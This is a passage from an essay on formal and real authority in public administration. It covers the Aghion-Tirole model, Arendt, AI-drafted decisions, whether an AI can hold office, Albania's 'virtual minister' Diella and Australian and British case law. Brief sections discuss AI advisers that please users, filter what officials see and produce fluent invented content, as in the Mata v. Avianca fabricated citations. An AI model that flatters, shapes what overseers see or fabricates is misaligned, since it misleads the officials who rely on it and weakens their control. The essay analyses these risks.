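The officer still benefits from this arrangement. If α is 0.8, she can expect 0.1B + 0.81 × 0.8B = 0.748B before accounting for her effort, compared with 0.1B if she had no engineer. Her right to decide adds very little to that sum, since she would still expect 0.73B if she gave the right to the engineer and both worked as hard as before. Formal authority makes a difference only when both know enough to disagree, which happens in 9% of cases. The engineer would probably work harder if she could no longer overrule him, so she might gain by giving up the right.

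Real authority can grow without anyone trying to take it. In the model, the superior's benefit from becoming slightly better informed is proportional to 1 − αe. With α at 0.8, this is 0.6 if the engineer is informed half the time, but only 0.28 if he is informed nine times in ten. The better informed he is, the less reason she has to check his work. Checking also has a drawback, because an engineer who expects her to discard his proposals has less reason to study the plans. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when a superior is overloaded or short of time, or when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. Their examples include outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only after it is finished.

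The model may also explain why officials keep secrets. With these numbers and β at 0.8, the engineer can expect 0.8b when the officer is informed and 0.9b when she is not, so he is better off if she stays uninformed, even though they agree about most things and he has no wish to dominate her. In general, a subordinate in this model wants to help his superior learn more only if β is greater than e. If he held formal authority himself, he would not have this reason for secrecy, because she could use what she learned only to advise him.

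Some of these results depend on convenient assumptions. The officer accepts every proposal because the model excludes proposals that would leave her worse off than doing nothing. If the engineer might favour a dangerous layout, she would have to be more careful. Aghion and Tirole note that she could then refuse to approve anything until he gave her evidence ruling out the harmful options. The model also assumes that people know either everything or nothing, whereas a real officer probably knows enough to recognise a blocked staircase. The 81% figure comes from numbers picked for illustration and is not an estimate of how often real officials defer to their staff.

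### Rule by nobody

When an officer signs a decision that someone else really made, the applicant may find it hard to get an explanation from anyone. For example, the officer may say that she followed an engineer's advice, and the engineer may say that he applied national guidance written by a committee that no longer exists.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", meaning a system of offices in which citizens can hold no one responsible. She thought this lack of accountability might make it the most tyrannical form of government.

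Dividing the work makes it easier for people to take part in something terrible. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?*, Heldring said that splitting up a repugnant task "makes every little step innocuous". After an Israeli court convicted Adolf Eichmann, who had organised deportations for the SS, he asked for clemency, saying he had been a mere instrument of the responsible leaders. Arendt, who had reported on the trial, rejected this kind of excuse. She compared a functionary who says anyone else could have done his job to a criminal who cites the crime statistics and says somebody had to commit the crime. For her, rule by nobody described a form of government but did not excuse the people who worked in it.

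An obvious objection is that somebody designed the system. Councillors passed the by-law, a manager decided that the engineer would not have to explain himself to applicants, and they or their successors can change both arrangements. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make a similar argument about government offices that use AI. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink", and argue that such sinks result from decisions about how to build the technology and the institution, not inevitably from AI. A government can avoid them by making sure that every decision leads back to a person who answers to elected officials. Schmitz and Bryson would regard anyone who designs an institution without this safeguard as negligent.

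They are right that rules have authors, so the applicant has somewhere to send his complaint. But the right to change a rule is also only formal authority. When the councillors consider amending the by-law, they will ask the licensing department which parts of it work, and they may have no way of checking the answer, so the amateur again depends on the expert. Arendt's description exaggerates, because an identifiable person acts at every stage, but it fairly describes what an applicant faces when only people who do not understand the rules can change them.

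### Emperors, secretaries and AI advice

Suppose the town uses an AI system in place of the fire engineer. The system reads the plans and drafts the decision, and the officer signs it. Her side of the model hardly changes: e becomes the probability that the system has analysed the plans correctly, and α measures how well its recommendations suit her aims. If it is usually right and she still has 400 applications, she will sign most of its drafts, and she will have less reason to check them as it improves.

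The subordinate's equation is harder to apply to an AI system, because b is a benefit to the subordinate himself and it is unclear whether an AI system has any such benefit. The model therefore gives good reason to expect officials to approve AI drafts, but not to expect the system to hide information to keep its influence. AI can also strengthen a superior's control, for instance if a president uses it to check what thousands of officials are doing.

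AI advice is also riskier than the model implies. Aghion and Tirole assume that a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it, so in 9% of cases the café stays shut. An AI system may produce a fluent draft anyway. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had made up. If the licensing system did the same, the officer would sign a fluent but mistaken draft in those 9% of cases, unable to tell it from the drafts in the 81% of cases where the advice was good.

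In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials who depend on AI could end up like Chinese emperors who kept the right to decide but could not read everything they were sent. Niu bases this argument on episodes from three dynasties.

In 207 BC, the Qin chief minister Zhao Gao presented a deer at court and called it a horse. He later punished the officials who had called it a deer, and after that everyone was afraid to contradict him. Niu compares this to training methods that reward AI models for pleasing their users. Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages, and the eunuchs gradually came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The modern counterpart is software that selects the documents an AI model reads before answering. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 and soon had more paperwork than one man could handle.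 Grand secretaries came to attach a draft reply to each document, and the emperor could approve the draft in red ink, much as an official might approve a draft written by AI.

The Ming case is the best historical evidence of the three. It closely resembles the model because one man held all the formal authority, had little time, and could accept a ready-made answer with a stroke of the brush. But the secretaries' draft did not always become the decision. Eunuchs often used the red brush on the emperor's behalf and could depart from the draft, and some emperors left documents unanswered for years.

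The deer fits less well, because the emperor did not lack information: he could see the animal, and he laughed at the mistake. Zhao Gao's power came from fear. The Tang eunuchs commanded the palace army, so control of the mail can explain only part of their influence. Most of the histories that condemn them were also written by scholar-officials, who competed with eunuchs for power. Niu chose the cases because each isolates one mechanism, which is a reasonable way to illustrate an idea. They make it plausible that advisers can take over decisions in this way, but they do not show how often rulers kept control.

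The statistical evidence is much weaker. Niu tested whether countries with more advanced online public services were less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures. The data covered ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, with 80 observations, each for one country in one year. When a country's score on the United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.1 higher, the database was about 10 percentage points less likely to include any failure there the following year. This result falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. A second method produced a result that meets the standard, but it used only six of the countries.

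Even a firm result would not show who decides. The index measures whether citizens can deal with the government online, not whether officials take advice from AI. The database includes only failures that somebody made public, and Niu acknowledges that a country with few recorded failures may be hiding them or may just have fewer. A direct test would be to randomly assign officials drafts from different AI systems and count how many final decisions changed depending on which system wrote the draft.

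The remedies in *The Chancellor Trap* make sense even without the statistics. Niu proposes that AI systems record the documents they found but left out, that officials explain their reasons before approving an important draft, and that every such draft come with a written case against it. In the model's terms, these measures either make it easier for the officer to become informed or force her to make more effort. They also slow her down, and since the town probably bought the system to save time, her managers will be tempted to drop them.

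An AI system could therefore gain real authority over café permits even though nobody had appointed it to an office. The nearest precedent in Weber's work for this kind of power is the expert adviser. The town would not have to decide whether a machine can be a licensing officer, and American rules on appointments would not obviously apply, just as they do not obviously apply to a president's advisers.

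The licensing officer would keep an important protection, since the system could not issue a permit against her will and she could reject its next draft. But she would need someone who could read a fire plan to help her judge whether to reject it, and by then the town might have let its engineer go.

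## Must an officeholder be a human being?

Suppose the town appoints the AI system itself as licensing officer, so that it grants and refuses permits without a human being signing them. Whether a town could do this depends on what an officeholder has to be. Lawyers and philosophers have suggested at least six requirements, and one way to test each is to look for people who held an office without meeting it. If others accepted such a person as the officeholder, the requirement can't be part of what an office is, though it may still be a sensible way to control officeholders.

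| Requirement | Someone who held office without it | Part of the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Ministers with no training for the post | No |
| Understanding the rules | Infant kings | For using the powers, but not for holding the office |
| Taking an oath | Edward VIII, who reigned for most of 1936 but never took the coronation oath | No |
| Answering for decisions | British monarchs, whose ministers answer for them | Disputed |
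| Responding to penalties | British monarchs, whom nobody can prosecute | No |
| Being removable | Popes, whom nobody can dismiss | No, but the office must be able to pass to someone else |

All these exceptions come from the top of a hierarchy, where Weber thought the holder was never purely a bureaucrat. A town would be unlikely to keep a licensing officer who couldn't read the by-law. The table therefore shows how broadly the word "office" can be applied, but not which human abilities an ordinary department could do without in its officials.

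Carpenter makes answering for decisions part of what an office is, while the American legal tests leave it out. The British arrangement suggests a compromise in which someone must answer for what the office does, but not necessarily the holder.

Passing the office on has rarely been a problem, because all human holders die. An AI system might run indefinitely, so if the town wanted the office to outlast it, the by-law would have to include a fixed term or a power of dismissal.

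### Infant kings

Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was eight months old. Alfonso XIII of Spain was born king in 1886, because his father had died the year before. Nobles governed England in Henry's name, and Alfonso's mother ruled Spain as regent until he turned sixteen. A baby cannot understand rules or make decisions, so these are the closest precedents for an officeholder who does not know he holds an office.

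Under Britain's Regency Act of 1937, a regent performs the royal functions while the monarch is under eighteen. The regent must be of age, must take oaths, and may not approve a bill that changes the order of succession. If the town copied this arrangement, the AI system would hold the title and a human regent would make every decision, which is the opposite of what the town wants. People also tolerated an infant king because they thought the crown was his by birth and expected him to grow up, and neither reason applies to an AI system.

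### Boards and companies

Nobody has held the British office of lord high treasurer since 1714. A board of commissioners has its powers instead, and the prime minister is normally the first commissioner. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the United States Supreme Court held that the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission could together be the "head" of a department, with the power to appoint inferior officers.

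A board can reach a decision that does not follow from what most of its members believe. Suppose three commissioners replace the licensing officer, and a café needs both adequate exits and an adequate alarm.

| | Exits adequate? | Alarm adequate? | Permit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First commissioner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second commissioner | Yes | No | No |
| Third commissioner | No | Yes | No |
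| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A three-member board can refuse a permit even though most of its members think the exits are adequate and most think the alarm is. List and Pettit used cases like this in *Group Agency* to argue that a group's judgments are not simply those of its members. Still, three people read the plans and voted, and the applicant can ask each of them to explain their vote.

Companies can hold positions of trust too. A father who leaves money for his children can make a bank the trustee, and it may manage the money for decades while its whole staff changes. English law sometimes requires less of such companies than of individuals. Someone who buys land from trustees normally needs a receipt from at least two of them, but a receipt from one trust corporation is enough. A company can't swear an oath, so when one applies to administer a dead person's estate, an English statute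 lets one of its officers swear on its behalf.

Legislatures have been more cautious about company directors. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a human being. Britain requires at least one human director on each board. Parliament passed a wider ban on companies as directors in 2015, but ten years later the government had not brought it into force. France lets one company sit on another's board if it names a permanent representative, who is liable as if he were the director.

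The corporate trustee is probably the best of these precedents for an AI officeholder, because the law has given duties to an artificial holder simply for convenience. But people at the bank decide how to invest the children's money. If they all resigned, the bank would still be the trustee but could do nothing until it hired others.

### Deciding in the public's name

A trustee acts for the benefit of the children. According to Dorfman and Harel, in *Reclaiming the Public*, public officials do something more, because they also speak and act in citizens' name. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, use this idea to argue that an algorithm cannot take an official's place. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

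1. Officials decide in the public's name, and the value of some decisions depends on who makes them and how, as well as on the result.
2. A decision is the public's own only if it is consistent with citizens' perspectives. Citizens can then be responsible for it.
3. This requires open debate, in which people can see how officials decide, take part and challenge the outcome.
4. AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions, and the cause lies in their structure, so it is not a passing fault.
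5. Therefore, decisions by AI algorithms are not public decisions, even when they are good ones.

Israel's Supreme Court relied on something like the first premise in 2009, when it struck down a law that let a private company run a prison. The majority objected to a business depriving people of their liberty for profit, and did not need to find that the company would treat prisoners worse than the state did. But the company's guards would have been human, so the first premise can't exclude AI systems by itself. It requires the right connection to the public, which a human being can also lack.

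The third premise is harder to apply than it looks. The council had debated the by-law and the applicant could appeal, but nobody debated the licensing officer's refusal on Monday. If a debated rule and a right of appeal are enough, an AI system could also pass the test, because the council could debate which system to use and what instructions to give it, and applicants could appeal against its decisions. Most human decisions would fail the test too if each one needed its own debate.

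Dorfman and Harel could answer that a human officer is always open to debate. An applicant might argue that people escape faster through one wide door than through two narrow ones, and the officer might see that he is right, even though nobody had thought of it when the council passed the by-law. A scoring algorithm with twelve fixed inputs cannot consider this argument. That is a good objection to such algorithms, but an AI system that reads and answers letters can at least take the argument as input. It may be hard to tell whether the system changed its decision because the argument was good or because the letter was long and confident. The claim about structure therefore seems true of some designs but not all, and the conclusion needs it to be true of all, since the fourth premise otherwise covers only what is "often" the case.

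Political theorists have looked for ways to let the public challenge decisions made by algorithms. The usual proposals are to tell an applicant what would have changed the result, or to open the system to inspection. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both promise to empower individuals but leave them dependent in new ways. She proposes a kind of explanation meant to help the public scrutinise power. If it worked, it would partly meet Dorfman and Harel's conditions.

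In *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, Frost (2024) expects a problem to remain even if engineers remove bias and opacity, because machine learning mostly does not fit into the arguments that officials have with one another and with elected politicians. Officials belong to what Frost calls communities of practice, and much of what they know is practical and unwritten. Frost thinks these arguments and this knowledge help officials keep track of citizens' many views of their own interests.

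Frost's argument is plausible for a department in which people talk to each other. A licensing officer who often has lunch with the housing officer may learn that flats above cafés have no fire escape. But a community of practice can also teach its members bad habits, such as the unwritten rules that Hofling's nurses followed. The argument also applies more to whole departments than to single posts, since adding one AI system to twenty officials who talk to each other would leave most of their conversation intact.

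### Holders nobody can punish

Schmitz and Bryson begin with officials' fear of losing their jobs. An official gives up much of her freedom to act on her own convictions in return for security, and she carries little blame as long as she follows the rules. This bargain works only with someone who cares about promotion, a pension and staying out of prison.

An AI system can respond to rewards and penalties, but Schmitz and Bryson point out that it is "just as easily designed to halt such responses". Developers, operators and hackers can change or delete whatever makes it avoid a penalty. Some philosophers have suggested disciplining artificial agents by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody would describe as holding the fly responsible.

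They still want governments to use AI. They would treat it, like files and procedures, as part of the structure through which people act, the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of the organisation. An official may cite a procedure to justify a refusal without making the procedure responsible for it, and they think she could cite an AI system's output in the same way. They set three conditions: every decision must lead back to an accountable human being, people must be able to check that the system works correctly, and the system must not weaken either the faithful application of the law or the government's ability to look after the public in the long run.

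An official can check a system's output without understanding how the system works. If it marks the points on which two documents disagree, the official can read both and see whether it is right. This argument is convincing for documents, but less so for fire plans in a town that has let its engineer go, because the remaining officials may not be able to judge them.

Responding to penalties is less clearly essential to office. American federal judges normally serve for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and nobody can sue them for damages over their rulings. They have these protections because people want judges who do not respond to threats. Schmitz and Bryson could reply that Congress can still remove a corrupt judge and that judges care about their reputations. They could add, probably rightly, that a whole civil service with such protection would be hard to control.

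Penalties also serve to deter officials from acting on their own interests. If an AI system has no interests of its own, the town might not need to deter it and could simply correct it, as it would a faulty weighing scale. The best reply is that whoever can correct the system can also corrupt it. If the mayor's nephew has the administrator's password, he can get a permit for any café in town. The town does need to deter him, so responsibility returns to a person.

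Schmitz and Bryson also argue that human officials keep one another in check partly because they are about equally powerful and want similar things. People can enlarge a digital system almost instantly, so this balance might not last if such a system held office. The argument would apply even to an AI system whose motives nobody could alter.

These arguments show that someone near each decision should have something to lose, but not that this person must hold the office, as the French rule on company directors illustrates. The person also needs real control. Schmitz and Bryson borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a machine she could not control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. In *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, Perl considers human oversight of this kind inadequate to protect people's rights and would instead adapt the rules of due process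 (fair procedure) to AI decisions.

### The same outlook in every town

A department can also suffer if all its officials think alike. In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka (2017) describes eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an American antipoverty agency. He started during the season when people apply for help with heating bills, just after the agency had stopped seeing anyone without an appointment. On his first day, a man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt sorry for the man, then wanted to put him in his place, and finally said blankly that he was just doing his job. That afternoon a colleague told Zacka to send her anyone he thought needed to see her, which gave him unexpected discretion over who got help.

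Zacka argues that the pressure of such work pushes officials towards one of three narrow outlooks, which correspond to those impulses. Caregivers attend only to the person in front of them, enforcers focus only on catching rule-breakers, and indifferent officials only on processing the next case. Each overlooks something that a public service owes people, though none of them is corrupt or incompetent. Colleagues with different outlooks can correct this, because a lenient official will notice what a strict one has missed and point it out. Zacka therefore wants managers to keep a range of balanced outlooks in the same office.

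In *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, Vredenburgh (2023) compares AI systems in public administration to officials who deal directly with the public, and argues that the systems often behave like the indifferent ones. If many agencies use them, indifference may crowd out other outlooks. In another article from the same year, summarised by the Diversity Reading List, she argues that it is good for officials to have some room to pursue their own purposes.

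Suppose 100 towns each have a licensing officer, and each officer has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that one narrow door is adequate for a café. If the officers decide independently, about ten towns will end up with dangerous cafés, and the chance that none will is only about one in 38,000. If all 100 towns instead use the same AI system, with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 90% chance that no town makes the mistake and a 10% chance that they all do. The average is ten towns in both cases. But human officers who disagree will probably compare notes eventually, whereas 100 identical answers give nobody a reason to recheck the decision.

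Variety can also be unfair, as it was for the asylum applicants whose chances depended on which immigration judge they got. Zacka might reply that judges mostly decide alone, so they miss the arguments between colleagues that make variety useful. Variety also does little good where the rule is clear. If the by-law requires two exits, every officer should apply it in the same way.

Towns could use different AI systems, or give copies of one system different personalities. Schmitz and Bryson dismiss the second idea as "faux personality plurality", since a supplier that can easily add a personality can also remove it. Using different suppliers would help more, although a few companies dominate the market. Vredenburgh's objection is a good reason not to give all the posts to one system, but it does not rule out a single town appointing an AI system.

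### Judging by results

On a functional view, an office requires only that its holder perform the duties reliably. A councillor might say that a licensing officer is there to stop people from dying in café fires, and that an AI system should have her post if it misses fewer blocked exits than she does. The examinations and diplomas Weber described moved in this direction by making training matter more than birth. And if early American customs inspectors could be officers with hardly any choice about what to do, human judgment can't be essential to every office.

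In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks what this view implies for rulers. Many philosophers defend democracy because it tends to protect rights and keep the peace better than other systems. Lechterman argues that if a future AI ruler could do this more reliably, and nobody could hack or manipulate it, these philosophers would have to accept a moral obligation to hand it power. Those who value democracy because it treats people as equals may also have no objection, since such a ruler would not live among its subjects and enjoy privileges at their expense. Lechterman finds more promise in the objection that people would feel alienated from laws they had no part in making, but doubts whether this would outweigh a dramatic reduction in injustice.

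In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. This support matters more here than it would for a purely legal question, because authority in Weber's sense depends on whether people will obey. But it is easy to tell a pollster that a machine could do better than one's own member of parliament, and the respondents did not have to obey a machine.

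Lechterman is more sceptical about electing a chatbot, because politicians also have to negotiate, manage staff and sit on committees. His objection is about ability, and he accepts that a more advanced AI agent might do all of this better than most people.

Other critics deny that better results are enough. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges, doctors and citizens owe certain people a human decision, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion. On this view, letting a machine decide degrades both the person whom the decision concerns and the person who should have made it. The argument is persuasive for a prison sentence, where someone arguably ought to face the defendant, but less so for a café permit, since many applicants would probably prefer a correct answer the same day.

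When a by-law requires cafés to have "adequate" exits, the council expects someone to consider each café on its merits. McCann, a Canadian legal scholar, holds that discretion does not lie in the algorithm itself, so automation can reduce the discretion that the legislature and the public expected officials to use. A functionalist could answer that an AI system that considers each café on its merits does what the council wanted. Whether that counts as discretion depends partly on whether the word implies that someone is responsible for the choice.

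Impostors are also a problem for the functional view. Suppose a retired fire chief forges a letter of appointment and issues flawless permits for a year. Although he has performed every duty reliably, he has never held the office, even if a court upholds his permits under the de facto officer doctrine, whereas a careless officer with a valid appointment does hold it. So performance can be a reason to appoint an AI system, but the law would still have to allow the appointment.

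### An AI president, or an AI officer

Atkinson (2020), in *Ai for President?*, argues that American law could allow a nonhuman to hold even the highest office. Atkinson imagines Ibm Letni, an AI system built in Silicon Valley, about to give its 29th State of the Union address. Letni would first have to be a full legal person. The Constitution then requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 years old and has lived in the country for 14 years. Thousands of documents prove Letni's age, and it also meets the residence requirement. In the story, scholars argue about whether Letni is "natural born" until voters settle the matter by electing it. Atkinson concludes that people who never want an AI president should amend the Constitution to limit the post to humans with biological brains.

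This argument depends mostly on its first step. The Coca-Cola Company is a legal person well over 35 years old, and nobody thinks it can run for president. American courts treat companies as persons under some clauses of the Constitution and not under others, so little follows from legal personhood alone. Atkinson could reply that a *full* legal person would have every right that a human being has. That is consistent, but it assumes most of what a sceptic would deny. Winning an election would not make an ineligible candidate eligible either, since a 30-year-old who wins is still below the minimum age of 35.

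The story also shows what might happen to an office whose holder does not age. Congress and the states have lifted the two-term limit for Letni, and after nearly three decades the reporter describes its power as almost infinite. By then it would be hard to distinguish the power of the presidency from Letni's own.

Lower offices have no such rules about age or birth. Under the American test, an officer holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority, and an AI system could do the work of such a position. Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices* notes that the Constitution distinguishes between creating an office and appointing someone to it. Congress could therefore create the post before anyone decided what might fill it.

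The difficulty comes with the appointment, because legal texts describe an officer as a person. The Congressional Research Service defines an officer as "a person" who occupies a certain kind of position, and the Office of Legal Counsel writes of "a person who would hold such a position". The Constitution bars any "Person holding any Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress, in a clause quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. None of these texts was meant to exclude AI, so an advocate could argue that "person" is only a habit of speech. The Constitution also calls the president "he", and nobody now thinks that this excludes women.

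The rules on oaths are a more serious obstacle. The Constitution requires all executive officers to swear or affirm that they will support it, and a federal statute sets the wording for any "individual" who takes office. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that "individual" in patent law means a human being, so an AI system cannot be an inventor. A court would probably read the oath statute the same way. Congress could change the statute but not the constitutional requirement, and judges would still have to decide whether an AI system that produces the right words has bound itself to anything.

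If an AI system cannot be an officer, that does not free the government to let it make an officer's decisions. A government can give software a title, as Albania did with its "virtual minister" in 2025, but the US Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that anyone appointed to exercise significant authority under federal law needs a constitutionally valid appointment. Someone who lost a federal licence because of an AI system's decision could therefore argue that no officer had decided their case.

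## What have courts and legislatures done when machines made official decisions?

Whether an officer has decided a case depends on what the law counts as a decision and to whom it attributes that decision. Courts and legislatures in several countries have dealt with both questions, mostly for programs much simpler than today's AI systems. Some treat the machine as a tool that an official uses. Some statutes treat its output as the act of a minister or a public authority. A few courts have held that output is not a decision if no person thought about it.

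### Albania's virtual minister

On 12 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced a cabinet member called Diella who was "not present physically but has been created virtually", according to CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society built it with Microsoft and later gave it a voice and an avatar in traditional dress, according to Digital Watch's *Diella 2.0 set to deliver 83 new AI assistants*. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

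Albania's president appointed Rama as prime minister by a decree of 12 September and appointed his cabinet by a decree of 15 September. According to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), provisions in both decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) pointed out that the list of ministers did not include Diella. Yet Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the decrees created a virtual ministry with an AI system at its head. People could therefore read the decrees as creating a new office or as giving the prime minister an extra task.

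Rama relied on the second reading when parliament met on 18 September. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, he let Diella speak, arguing that the decree had made it one of his responsibilities, and linked this to his own speaking time. The avatar's message, shown on the chamber's screens, was closer to the first reading: "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members walked out.

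Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party then asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the two provisions. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any statute provided for. They also said he had bypassed the constitutional rules for appointing ministers.

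The judges considered the case on paper on 26 May 2026 and rejected it by a majority on 8 October. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the court's statement from that day. The judges noted that the question was new and held that using AI cannot change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. They based this on the rule of law.

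They then asked whether they could review the decrees at all, and considered three grounds.

| What the constitution lets the court review | Why the case did not qualify |
| --- | --- |
| Normative acts, meaning general rules | The provisions concerned one person, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures by themselves |
| Disputes over powers between branches of government | The 39 members were not a party to any such dispute, and it did not directly harm them |
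| The eligibility and election of constitutional officials, and the other posts they may not hold | Whatever the decrees called it, Diella was not a constitutional official |

The court published its full reasons on 9 November. In passages quoted by Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges described the virtual minister, Diella, as an AI program without a body and an instrument for processing data in public procurement. They said it is not a natural person with legal capacity, cannot act independently and has no rights of its own. Nor is it a ministry, because it has no organisation, separate property or legal responsibility for what it does. According to the headline of 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026), the judges also considered creating the platform to be within the prime minister's competence and said that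 Diella performs no public functions.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions as incompatible with the constitution. They must therefore have thought that the court could review the decrees, so the judges disagreed about the court's power of review as well as the nature of a chatbot.

The ruling was narrow. The court found that nobody had appointed an AI minister, so it had no such appointment to uphold. It also struck nothing down, and the decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) noted. The principle that a tool cannot transfer public powers is clear, but the judges did not have to apply it to a contract that Diella had awarded. If a losing bidder challenged such a contract, a court would have to determine who had chosen the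 winner.

Under the third ground, the court could presumably have examined the appointment if Rama had chosen a human who was ineligible to be a minister. Because he gave the title to something that cannot hold the post, there was no appointment to examine. The reasoning is consistent, but it has the odd result that the opposition could not use the rules on who may hold an office to object to a machine that had only the title.

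### What Diella did in procurement

Accounts of Diella's work differ. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had any real part in decisions. On e-Albania it was still greeting users and answering simple questions, and the government had not disclosed Diella's training data, its code or who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". Digital Watch, however, described Diella as overseeing certain state technology contracts. Charter 97 (2026) cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial.

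In August 2026, eight months after that analysis, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described the procurement work as a plan. Rama had said Diella would "eventually" help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. This fits DW's account better. That account allows for some limited use in technology contracts, but the German experts' finding is hard to assess without knowing which decisions improved and what officials had done before. Diella was probably a minor aid to officials for most of its first year, which made it easy for the judges to call it an instrument.

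### A letter that nobody decided to send

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australian judges considered a letter that looked like an official decision. A taxpayer who owed the tax office a large sum had asked it to waive the interest. The letter he received, in the name of a deputy commissioner, said the office had agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

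An officer had typed some details into a computer system, which used a template to produce the letter. He had not read the letter before it went out, and he had not decided to waive the interest. Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench therefore held that the tax office had made no decision. They reasoned that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act, and that the letter was an outward act that expressed no such conclusion.

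Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as governments automated more of their work. He was also concerned about people who receive what any reasonable reader would take for an official decision but cannot see whether anyone thought about it. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

The case involved a template and a careless officer, nothing like modern AI. The majority also took their test from an earlier immigration case, *Semunigus* (1999), which concerned when a human decision-maker had finished deciding. It made sense to look for a mental process there, because an official may change her mind until she announces the result. The test less clearly suits a system that was never meant to involve anybody's mind.

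If it did apply, neither an automated refusal of a café permit nor an automated approval would be a decision. An applicant who borrowed money and hired staff after receiving a permit could find that it had no legal force. An applicant who was refused might have trouble challenging the refusal, since the main Australian statute on judicial review mostly concerns "decisions", although the constitution gives the courts other ways to control federal officers.

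The same reasoning helped a British taxpayer in *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017). The company had received a penalty for filing its tax return late. The statute required an officer to impose the penalty, but a computer had done so automatically, so a tax tribunal held that the penalty was invalid. Decisions at that level do not bind other tribunals, but the tax authority sends enormous numbers of automatic notices, and the same argument could have invalidated many of them.

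Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which allows the tax authority itself to do anything that a tax officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". Parliament backdated the rule, so acts that the tribunal had treated as lacking a human decision became valid acts of the authority.

### Statutes that supply a decision-maker

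Legislatures can avoid the problem by including an attribution rule. Australia's Parliament added one to the Migration Act 1958 in 2001, as section 495A. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions or use powers "under the Minister's control", and the minister "is taken to have" made any decision that a program makes under such an arrangement. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for the secretary, the department's senior official.

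In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the secretary of state's decisions to be made by one of his officers or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The Act openly allows a computer to decide, whereas the Australian statutes treat the minister or the secretary as having decided. The officer's responsibility for the computer's operation may be a narrower duty than answering for each decision.

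Long before computers, the law attributed decisions to people who had never seen them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court considered a wartime order to take over a factory, which an official had made in the name of a minister who had not looked at the case himself. The court held that the official's decision was the minister's own, because ministers have too much business to deal with personally and must answer to Parliament for what their officials do. Under the newer statutes the minister is no further from the decision than he was in 1943, but there is no longer an official who has read the file.

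The Australian provision covers things that the minister "may" do as well as things he "must" do, so its wording does not confine programs to cases where the rules leave no choice. As a safeguard for applicants, section 495B allows the minister to replace a program's decision with a more favourable one if the program was not working correctly. But this helps only when somebody notices the fault, and it does not cover a program that works as its designers intended but applies the law wrongly.

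### Decisions without an official

German law is more restrictive. Since 2017, section 35a of the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means, but only if another legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment".

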